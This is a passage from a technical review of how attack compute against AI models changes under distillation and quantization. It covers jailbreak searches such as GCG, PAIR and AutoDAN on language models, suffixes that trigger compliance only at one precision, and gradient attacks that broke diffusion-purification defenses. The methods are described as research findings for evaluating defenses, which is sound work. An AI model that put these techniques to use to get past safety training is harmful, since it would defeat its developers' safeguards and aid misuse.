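As its developers intended, SafeRL reduced the success rate of PAIR, which attacks in ordinary language, from 98 to 75 percent. But GCG's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent, and the same pattern appeared on the second set of requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise to training on naturally worded attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings of odd tokens. This is plausible, but it explains a lack of improvement better than it explains why the model became easier to attack.

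Attacks aimed at a single category of harm may also need much more or less computation than the average. On SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50 percent success in some categories as in others, and harassment was among the hardest to obtain. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient on SafeRL than on the model without the extra training.

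### Attack compute and defense compute

If attacks take less computation, a developer can respond by putting more computation into defense. One such defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to the training data with the correct answers, retrains, and repeats. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation this takes for models of different sizes. The experiments mainly used language models turned into classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam. A classifier's mistakes are unambiguous, so the experiments needed no judge to decide whether an attack had worked, and even tiny models can do these tasks.

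Before adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all movie reviews, but it fooled the largest, with nearly 12 billion parameters, on fewer than 20 percent. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models consistently needed more search steps to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of all sizes needed a similar number. The Qwen2.5 result is consistent with the small resistance factor in the risk-compute curves.

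Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's size matters less because its training set is very large and much of it was written by larger models. If they are right, distilled students may behave more like Qwen2.5 than like Pythia, since they too learn from a larger model's output. In that case, the number of attack steps would change little, and the attacker would keep most of the saving per step.

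Adversarial training worked quickly. On several tasks, five rounds brought the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20. The researchers then asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate after the developer has spent a given amount on defense. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the relationship is roughly a line of slope $s$:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}, \qquad s<1.$$

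The slope was below 1 at every model size. With $s=0.5$, for example, doubling the compute used for defense would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much as before. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so a developer who makes models smaller is moving in the direction that favors the attacker. Howe and colleagues think that defense could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues as models grow.

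Small models also learned defenses that carried over less well to attacks elsewhere in the prompt. After training against attack strings at the end of the prompt, large models kept most of their protection when the string appeared a little earlier. On some tasks, the smallest models' protection against these earlier strings improved only slowly or stopped improving.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the public data from these experiments, having registered the method before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covers 16 training runs on the spam task, with Pythia models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the computation needed to bring GCG's success rate, after 128 steps, down to 10 percent. For a model with $N$ parameters,

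$$C_{\text{defense}} \propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, took computation proportional to $N$ in this family. Defense as a share of pretraining therefore fell as $N^{-0.40}$, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

For a student one tenth the size of its teacher, this means about a quarter of the defense computation ($10^{0.60}\approx 4$), but 2.5 times as large a share of a pretraining budget ($10^{0.40}\approx 2.5$). The computation needed for an attack would still fall further, to a tenth, because the target fixes the number of search steps and each step takes a tenth as much computation on the student.

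For the attack to take as much computation on the student as on the teacher, the student would have to withstand about ten times as many steps. With a slope below 1, that requires more than ten times the student's adversarial training computation, or more than 2.5 times what the teacher needed. This estimate is only illustrative and doesn't forecast results for chat models, because it combines two results with different success targets, both from classifiers. It does suggest that adversarial training alone would take a lot of computation to offset what an attacker saves by targeting a smaller model.

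The exponent may be too low because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which Canale thinks probably inflated the cost for small models. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but their estimated exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to settle the question. Two other tasks gave exponents of 0.35 and 0.40. When the developers' side trained against random tokens instead of GCG, no model of any size reached the 10 percent target, so the choice of training attack mattered more there than the size of the budget.

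### What small models do in practice

Downloadable chat models vary far more than these controlled families. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, first posted in 2025, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models with up to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including plain requests. The average success rate was above 40 percent on 61 percent of the models. On 37 percent, plain requests worked more than half the time, which leaves an attacker little reason to search for an attack.

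Model size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (+0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1). For two attacks built on elaborate templates, larger models were more vulnerable, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. Larger models were not consistently better at resisting GCG either. It succeeded on 51 percent of questions to the 0.6B version of Qwen3, 70 percent for the 4B version and 67 percent for the 14B version. Since each attempt on a small model takes less compute, a successful attack also takes less if attempts work about equally often.

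The small models sometimes appear to resist an attack because they aren't capable enough to follow it. In the MobiLlama family, plain requests worked on more than half the questions, but an attack that starts with harmless conversation and gradually steers toward the harmful request succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, because the models lost track of the conversation and gave irrelevant replies. Even successful attacks on weak models often produced repetitions of the same generic phrases. A success that takes little compute on a small model may therefore be less useful to an attacker than one that takes more compute on a large model, and neither success rates nor FLOP counts measure this difference.

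The survey supports the Tulu 3 result on training stages. SFT-only models were usually more robust than versions of the same models with DPO added. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on three vulnerable small models. The average attack success rate fell from 58 to 10 percent, but the gradual conversation attack worked almost as well as before. Most of the survey compares models that differ in several ways at once, so it is better evidence of which factors correlate with the weakness than of which ones cause it.

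### Distilled students

The survey's results for distilled models make it hard to predict whether distillation will make white-box attacks easier or harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned small Qwen models on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. According to Wang and colleagues, these students were substantially more vulnerable than the models they started from, especially to plain requests, which worked on 27 percent of questions for the 1.5B student and 51 percent for the 7B student. But GCG succeeded on only 31 percent of questions for the 1.5B student, compared with more than half for ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models of similar size. One possible reason is that the student starts its response with reasoning, while GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model start by agreeing.

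Two other 1.5B students of the same teacher family were trained on data that included reasoning about safety. Across the 12 methods, attacks on these two students succeeded an average of 6.7 and 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for DeepSeek's own 1.5B student. If an attempt takes the same compute on each student, a success at the lowest rate takes 18 times as much compute as one on DeepSeek's student. That increase would more than cancel an eightfold saving from using a smaller model.

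Distillation can also weaken safety training when the data contain nothing harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares students before and after distillation on harmless instructions. For a student based on Google's Gemma, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose by 35 percentage points after distillation with the usual chat formatting, but by only 3 after distillation without it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer the safety of OpenAI's o1-mini to smaller models. Attacks on the teacher worked only 3.1 percent of the time, but the students became less safe after distillation.

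These experiments compare a student before and after distillation, and they count successful attacks without measuring the computation used. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) does attack distilled students, but to test whether the resulting attacks work on other models. To measure how distillation changes the computation an attack's search needs, researchers would have to run the same attack on a teacher and its student for hundreds of steps and plot success against FLOPs for both. They would also need a third model, the same size as the student but trained without the teacher, to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size.

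## Experiments on quantized language models

Distillation produces a new network, while quantization keeps the old one and rounds its weights. A quantized model might refuse fewer harmful requests, or it might be about as safe but vulnerable to different inputs. An attacker might also need less computation to find an input that works. Experiments show that rounding changes which attacks work, and that some quantized models refuse less often. No one appears to have shown that a gradient-based search takes less computation on a quantized model, and there are good reasons to expect little saving.

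### Faster replies, but not a faster search

Quantization greatly reduces memory use and speeds up generation for ordinary users. In Qwen's speed tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 used 14.4 gigabytes of GPU memory at 16 bits and about 5.5 at 4 bits. On vLLM, a program for serving language models, it generated 84 tokens per second at 16 bits and about 150 at 4 bits.

Quantized models run faster because the chip reads less data for each token. When the chip processes many tokens together, one read serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The common 4-bit formats don't speed up the arithmetic, because they still multiply in 16 bits. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports speedups of 1.35 to 2.12 times for one reply at a time, but only 1.02 times for Gemma 3 12B generating 256 replies at once. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also found that the speed advantage had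 disappeared at 256.

A GCG step that scores 128 candidates of 100 tokens each runs 12,800 tokens through every layer, far more than the number at which 4-bit weights still save time. An attacker who samples hundreds of replies in parallel instead of searching also loses the speedup.

Quantization may not speed up attack code, even for single replies. Researchers usually write attack code with the general-purpose Transformers library, because serving programs don't compute gradients. In that library, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model generated 40 tokens per second at 16 bits and 43 or 32 at 4 bits, depending on the format.

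Chips that multiply directly in 4 bits could change this. *Quartet* (2025) trains language models in 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. It processed prompts up to 1.41 times faster than 8-bit arithmetic, and the gain grew with batch size. A search could benefit too, because scoring candidates is the same kind of work as processing prompts. The training also shows that low precision doesn't, in principle, rule out computing gradients.

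### Gradients through rounded weights

Quantization software usually divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.12 to 0.18, the levels are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. Converting it back to 16 bits still gives 0.04, because the 4-bit version doesn't store the original value.

This rounding doesn't prevent an attacker from computing a gradient for the input. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by the rounded weights $\hat{W}$ to get the output $y$, the backward pass needs

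$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \hat{W}^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}.$$

The attack treats the rounded weights as constants, so the difficulty lies in the software rather than the rounding. Integer kernels, the low-level GPU routines that multiply by the stored weights, are written mainly for serving models, and many have no backward pass.

The problem is worse if the software also rounds the values that pass between layers. The output then changes in jumps as the input changes, and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding during the backward pass. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) uses this estimator in an attack that changes the stored weights instead of the prompt. That attack, too, computes its gradients from weights restored to 16 bits.

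Agnihotri and colleagues used a 16-bit copy of their INT4 model (a plain 4-bit integer version) because the INT4 model had no backward pass. They checked that the copy's weights matched the INT4 model's restored weights bit for bit, and they tested the finished attack on the INT4 model itself. Using a 16-bit copy gives up the memory saved by quantization. This hardly matters for a model with 4 billion parameters, which needs about 8 gigabytes instead of 2. But Qwen2.5 72B takes up 136 gigabytes at 16 bits and 40 at 4 bits, so in Qwen's tests the 16-bit model needed two 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of one.

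An attacker can keep most of the memory saving by restoring the weights layer by layer, a method that *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced for fine-tuning. The software stores the weights in 4 bits and expands each block to 16 bits only when a forward or backward pass uses it. Gradients pass through these frozen weights to small trainable add-ons, and the same calculation can continue back to the input.

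QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, but an attacker searching for inputs would save a smaller share. Most of the 780 gigabytes holds data for updating the weights, which the attacker never does. The 16-bit weights alone take up 130 gigabytes and the 4-bit model about 41, so quantization cuts the attacker's memory use to roughly a third. Intermediate values add little for short inputs. With one training sequence on a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradients for the inputs to the add-ons that QLoRA trains took 567 megabytes, or 18 with recomputation, compared with 5 gigabytes for the weights.

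The method works only if the software has a backward pass for the quantization format used. Two 4-bit formats can round the same weight differently, so an attack found on a model in one format may not work on the same model in the other. Restoring the weights also takes time. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) measured it at 30 to 40 percent of running time on a 32-billion-parameter model. This share would be smaller in a search that scores many candidates together, since the weights are restored once per batch, but the search would still be slower than one on 16-bit weights that fit in memory. Layer-by-layer restoration therefore helps people with small GPUs attack larger models, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

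### Refusals before and after rounding

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the 16-bit Qwen3-4B with three quantized versions. INT8 and INT4 round to 8 and 4 bits, while AWQ is a 4-bit method meant to protect the weights that matter most for typical inputs. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which contains harmful requests, and DeceptionBench, which tests willingness to go along with deception. They also ran SORRY-Bench on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

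| Share of replies | 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, deceptive replies | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests fulfilled | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies | 3.1% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 42.0% |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, only the INT4 version fulfilled more harmful requests than the original, with 57 out of 300 compared to 44. The researchers ran the test once and gave no confidence intervals, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The 11-point rise in deceptive replies is less likely to be chance.

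The small model's 21-point rise may have occurred simply because the model was too badly damaged to write a proper refusal. Under INT4, 42 percent of its replies got stuck in repetition, and its score on a programming test fell from 41 to 9 percent.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives stronger evidence of lost safety. It compares 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven versions used AWQ or GPTQ, another 4-bit method, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. In seven of these eleven, the quality of ordinary answers held up but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose. A second judge model relabeled a large sample of the replies, and its labels confirmed all seven cases.

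Something besides the number of bits must also affect the refusal rate. Kadadekar also tested GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home. The 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF versions and the main 4-bit one all changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points. The AWQ and GPTQ versions, which also store weights in 4 bits, changed it by as much as 57 points by the same measure.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) found much smaller changes in six small models converted to INT4. One refused less often, two refused more often and three didn't change, and no refusal rate moved by more than 10 percentage points. The paper nevertheless describes quantization as effectively disabling safeguards, which these numbers don't support. Every rate is also a multiple of 10 percent, so the test may have used only ten prompts. Refusal rates at full precision ranged from 20 to 100 percent, so the differences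 between models were much larger than the effect of quantization.

Quantization sometimes makes a model much less safe, but the effect depends on the model and the quantization method. A general warning that 4-bit models are unsafe would therefore be too strong, but the original model's safety test results may not hold for a quantized copy.

### Suffixes that work at one precision

To see whether the two versions have different weaknesses, Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would make the INT4 model comply while the 16-bit model refused. They used 24 SORRY-Bench requests for the search and kept 426 for testing. The 500-step search took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The table shows the share of test requests that got a compliant reply, according to two judges.

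| Judge and model | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, 16 bits | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| Language-model judge, INT4 | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| Phrase check, 16 bits | 38.3% | 44.6% |
| Phrase check, INT4 | 46.2% | 80.1% |

According to the language-model judge, the gap between the two models widened from 8.22 to 13.62 percentage points. The 16-bit model fulfilled 14 fewer requests and the INT4 model fulfilled 9 more, so most of the widening came from the 16-bit model becoming more cautious, which does not help someone attacking the INT4 model. The gap was 25 points on the 24 requests used in the search, so part of the effect did not carry over to new requests.

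The phrase check showed a gap of 35.45 points because it counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliant. The search rewarded the INT4 model for beginning with agreement, which is almost exactly what this check measures. In a sample of 64 held-out requests, the number of INT4 replies that opened with agreement rose from 2 to 37, but many of these replies contained nothing harmful. Kadadekar found that phrase matching can be very inaccurate even without an attack, with refusal rates up to 65 points away from the judge model's.

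This experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to attack the INT4 model alone, because half of the search's objective was to keep the 16-bit model from complying. An attacker targeting only the INT4 model could drop that half and might do better.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for a separate suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, which is an easier task. They counted a success when the lower-precision version complied and the higher-precision version refused. With 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions, their success rate averaged 99.5 percent across four models, and successful searches took about 21 steps. They also succeeded on 84 percent of requests with BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit floating-point formats that use the same amount of memory. A small difference in rounding can therefore decide whether a well-chosen prompt works.

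The reverse search also worked. With at most 200 steps, the searches found suffixes that worked only in FP16 for 62 to 92 percent of requests, depending on the model, and suffixes that worked only in BF16 for 52 to 72 percent. If one format were just less safe than the other, the search should have succeeded in only one direction. The experiments didn't include a reverse search for integer formats. The success rates rely on a phrase check, so they probably overstate how much harmful content the models produced.

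A search of this kind takes longer than an ordinary one because it has to run both the full-precision and quantized models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 9.97 seconds per step, compared with 5.31 for standard GCG. The extra time would be worthwhile only if the attacker needs the prompt to look harmless when someone tests it on the full-precision model.

### Searching on the quantized model itself

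An older experiment did attack a quantized model directly. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) put 56 harmful questions to Vicuna 13B and had people judge the replies. They then attacked an AWQ version, both by repeating the prompt search on it and by reusing prompts found on the full model. They also reused those prompts on a GPTQ version.

| Attack | Full model | Search on AWQ | Reused on AWQ | Reused on GPTQ |
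|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |

Attacks found at full precision succeeded a quarter to a half less often on the quantized versions, which is more evidence that the weaknesses differ. Searching on the AWQ version recovered much of the loss, but GCG still worked less often than on the full model. If an attempt takes the same compute on both, a success on AWQ takes 1.4 times as much. Plain requests, with no attack, succeeded more often on AWQ than on the full model (44.6 percent compared with 33.9 percent).

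AWQ may have lowered GCG's success by making gradients less useful, without making the model more resistant. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) describes an earlier finding that extreme quantization had this effect on image classifiers, which made them look more robust than they were. On AWQ, GCG's success fell 27 points, while that of AutoDAN and PAIR, which don't need gradients, fell only 7 and 9. The test used 56 questions and one model, so this is only a plausible explanation.

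Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed earlier compression research and found contradictory results. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, argue that quantization can improve robustness. They tested 12 models, before and after quantization, on programming problems whose text they had altered with random capitals, synonyms, or a translation into German and back. The quantized model lost less accuracy in 51.59 percent of comparisons, and the original model in 42.86 percent.

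The quantized versions did better in 65 comparisons and the originals in 54, a split that chance would often produce. The quantized versions did better mainly among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while above 7 billion the originals were usually more robust. Fang and colleagues suggest that rounding acts like noise and makes a model less sensitive to small changes. Even if they are right, random rewording is a much weaker test than a search for the worst input. A model that still writes correct code after a synonym swap may also be no better at refusing a harmful request.

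## When costly gradients were mistaken for robustness: diffusion purification

Poor gradients can make a model look harder to attack than it is, as happened with some extremely quantized image classifiers. They had the same effect on a larger scale with diffusion purification, a defense that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. The defense did very well in its first tests, partly because computing an accurate gradient through it took more memory than a GPU has. When researchers later computed better gradients, its measured robustness fell by more than a third, and that of some related defenses fell almost to zero.

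### Cleaning an image with noise

The defense uses an ordinary diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the version that most later studies attack. It first mixes the incoming image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

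where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The noise drowns out the attacker's small changes, and the model fills in detail typical of ordinary images. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. The approach is attractive because it works with an existing classifier and doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance.

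The main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range. DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack, was 70.64 percent, compared with 65.24 percent for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, DiffPure reached 41 to 44 percent with a limit of 4/255.

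### The adjoint method

A gradient for DiffPure has to pass through every denoising step, so ordinary backpropagation runs into the same memory limit as an attack on an image generator's noise. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory needed for five steps of a 2-gigabyte model at up to 25 gigabytes for 256-by-256-pixel images. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 500 gigabytes.

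Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method. The denoising steps approximate a differential equation that describes how the image changes as the noise disappears. The adjoint method starts from the cleaned image and solves a second equation in the opposite direction to compute the gradient. It reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient would be exact if the computer could solve both equations exactly, but numerical errors can make the reconstructed images differ from those the defense produced, which makes the gradient wrong.

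The defense also draws new noise on each run, so the same image gives slightly different results. Attackers therefore average the gradient over several runs, 20 in most of these studies. Many earlier tests of purification used a cruder shortcut called BPDA, which runs the real purifier in the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function in the backward pass.

### A shorter chain as a stand-in

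A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used this to approximate the gradient of a 100-step defense. They ran the purifier in 20 steps, the most that fit in 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, and computed an ordinary gradient through that shorter chain. They used this gradient to alter the image, then tested the altered image on the full defense. Both versions used the same network, which needed no further training.

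In a 200-step attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38 percent when the attack used the adjoint gradient. It was 46.84 percent when the attack approximated the gradient with a 20-step chain, 50.12 percent with ten steps and 62.93 percent with four. Shorter chains gave worse approximations, but even four steps gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method.

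Lee and Kim also tested a version of the defense that denoises without randomness in ten steps, few enough to compute the exact gradient. Robust accuracy was 70.47 percent against attacks using the adjoint gradient, 35.96 percent with the exact gradient and 36.41 percent with the gradient of a four-step stand-in. This is the clearest evidence that the adjoint gradient inflated the measured robustness, because the defense and the search algorithm were the same each time.

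The choice of attack also mattered. Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With the stand-in gradient, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60 percent under AutoAttack but only 46.84 percent under projected gradient descent.

Weak gradients had also hidden that guidance was a bad design choice in another defense, GDMP. Guidance pulls the cleaned image back toward the input during denoising to preserve its content. The table shows Lee and Kim's results for GDMP with and without guidance.

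| Guidance | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, shorter chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| By pixel difference | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| By structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance seemed to make no difference under BPDA but turned out to be harmful under attacks with better gradients, presumably because it pulls the image back toward the attacker's version.

These tests were still slow. With 30 network runs per purification, one evaluation of the 512 test images took almost ten days on an A100 (a data-center GPU), or about 28 minutes per image.

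### Exact gradients by recomputation

Recomputation, which saves memory in attacks on image generators, also gives an exact gradient through a purifier without shortening the chain. The computer saves the unfinished image $x_t$ at each step, along with the noise it drew, and applies the chain rule as it repeats the steps in reverse order:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

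Here $x_{t-1}$ is the image after the next denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) used an early version that split the chain into segments.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, combined recomputation with 200 attack steps and 20 random runs per gradient, and measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 45.83 percent. They compare this with the original figure of 71.29 percent and with 51.13 percent when the attack used the shorter chain, both for a larger classifier than the one behind the 46.84 percent result. The attack through the shorter chain therefore produced about four fifths of the drop from 71.29 to 45.83 percent.

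Exact gradients alone were not enough. An earlier team had also used recomputation but measured 53.52 percent, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few attack steps or random runs. Doubling either number in their own attack made no further difference. The attack fit in memory but still required heavy computation, because it ran the denoising network 400,000 times per image (100 denoising steps, 200 attack steps and 20 random runs).

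The same team tested whether the long chain had made the defense stronger. With a sampler that adds no new noise during denoising, robust accuracy was 41.21 percent with 100 steps and 41.41 percent with one. An attack on the one-step version needs a hundredth as many network runs, so the other 99 steps had made testing take more computation without adding robustness. With DiffPure's original sampler, cutting the chain to five steps lowered robust accuracy to 31.25 percent. But accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 90.49 to 68.75 percent, so the shortened purifier was probably just damaging the pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that defenders may gain little by adding steps to complicate an attack.

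### Mistakes in the exact gradients

Recomputation is also easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak* (2024, last revised in February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. One came from rounding. If the recomputation code stored the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the forward pass, the repeated steps ran at slightly different times. Over 100 steps, the error grew as large as the gradient itself. With corrected code, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure to 48.05 percent, compared with the 62.11 percent that Liu and colleagues had reported.

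A more serious error affected tests of MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates the cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Standard software does not compute gradients through this kind of guidance by default, so the original tests had no meaningful gradient and reported robust accuracy of about 92 percent. When the gradient through the guidance was included, robust accuracy was 26 to 28 percent with a majority vote over 128 purified copies. The classifier labeled every copy correctly for only 3 to 4 percent of images.

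In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a related defense that cleans the image in 1,500 steps with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Recomputation kept memory use constant but took about twice as long per step. Under BPDA, the defense's robust accuracy was 49.80 percent, close to the 54.90 percent its developers reported for a slightly different version. Under the exact gradient, with 100 attack steps at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 6.08 percent.

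### Where the measurements now stand

How robust a randomized defense appears depends on how many tries the attacker gets, as with language models that sample their replies. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticized tests based on one purification because an attacker can submit the same image again. The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers differ somewhat between rows.

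| Source | Gradient | Attack steps | What the defense must get right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | Set by AutoAttack | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | 200 | One purification | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | 20-step chain | 200 | One purification | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 200 | One purification | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | One purification | 48.05% |
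| Du and colleagues | Exact | 100 | The average of 50 | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 100 | A majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 100 | All ten, at every attack step | 17.19% |

The exact-gradient results for one purification, an average or a majority vote lie between 39 and 48 percent. The last row is for a much more persistent attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives a similar worst-case estimate for a weaker defense with only nine denoising steps. In its test, which ran on two A100s for two days, 14.1 percent of 64 images survived 100 attack steps.

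Counting failures carelessly can also make an attack look too strong. *DiffAttack* reported a robust accuracy of 46.88 percent for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues got 61.57 percent when they reran the attack and averaged over 50 purifications of each final image. They warn that stopping at the first random failure overstates an attack's success.

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22 and 34 percent for two classifiers, using 50 attack steps and perturbations of up to 4/255. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93 and 44.39 percent for the same classifier designs. The new figures come from only 100 images, so they could be off by several points.

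Some of the robustness survived. When the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each color value, Du and colleagues measured 77.65 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the original 78.58. DiffPure also held up against black-box attacks, which don't use gradients. In tests by Li and colleagues on photographs of house numbers, its accuracy stayed above 91 percent under four such attacks, compared with 93.93 percent on unaltered images.

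Li and colleagues also built a stronger purifier, ADBM, by fine-tuning the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes as well as noise. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 47.7 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for DiffPure under the same attack. An adversarially trained classifier reached 70.72 percent on this test, but its accuracy fell to 8.48 and 28.98 percent under two kinds of change it had not been trained on. ADBM's accuracy on those was 49.6 and 63.3 percent.

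Lee and Kim proposed a defense that purifies the image eight times, and it kept 55.82 percent accuracy under attack. This number is less certain because the defense takes 470 denoising steps, while the strongest surrogate they used to approximate its gradient took only seven. An attack using the exact gradient might lower the accuracy considerably.

Even the surviving robustness depends on the limits researchers set for the attacker. Kassis and colleagues tried an attack that makes smooth changes across whole regions of a picture. It limits how different the picture looks to a person instead of how much each color value changes. Under this attack, DiffPure's robustness was at most 3.13 percent, even with majority voting.

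Testing practice has only partly improved. The purifier in *NADD* (2026) takes 38 steps, few enough for testers to compute the full gradient, but *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) still relies on the shorter-chain approximation.

### From purifiers to generators

If part of a defense's measured strength comes from the difficulty of computing gradients, that part disappears when someone finds a better way to compute them. Researchers did this to DiffPure without a distilled model. Lee and Kim ran the existing network in fewer steps, and later teams used more computation to reduce memory use. The 40 percent or so that remains under exact gradients must have another source, since a one-step purifier has it too.

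An attack on an image generator also sends gradients through a chain of denoising steps, but the attacker can choose the starting noise freely and needs a recognizable picture of something the developer tried to prevent. Someone attacking a purifier may make only small changes to an existing picture, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Because the purifier also draws noise that the attacker can't control, attacks on it average each gradient over 20 runs. Someone running a generator privately can fix all the random choices and use a single run.

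A shorter chain may also approximate a generator less well than it approximates DiffPure. DiffPure adds only a moderate amount of noise, so most of the original image remains and the 20-step and 100-step versions should produce similar results. A generator starts from pure noise, and changing the number of steps can change the whole image. Generators have their own gradient shortcuts, but the accuracy of the 20-step approximation on DiffPure is weak evidence of how well those shortcuts work.

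## Experiments on few-step image generators

Nobody appears to have tested whether the 14-fold saving in compute per gradient on Stable Diffusion 3.5 leads to a 14-fold saving for a successful attack. Testing this would require running the same attack on a few-step model and its teacher and recording the compute used for each. The best evidence on the search itself comes from researchers who adjust a generator's starting noise so that the picture fits the prompt better. Their aim is harmless, but an attacker could run the same search with a different score.

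### Tuning the starting noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, tuned the noise of one-step generators. Their method generates a picture, scores it with four networks, three of them trained on human preferences, and moves the noise in the direction that raises the total score:

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\Big[K(\epsilon_k) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\epsilon_k,p),p\big)\Big].$$

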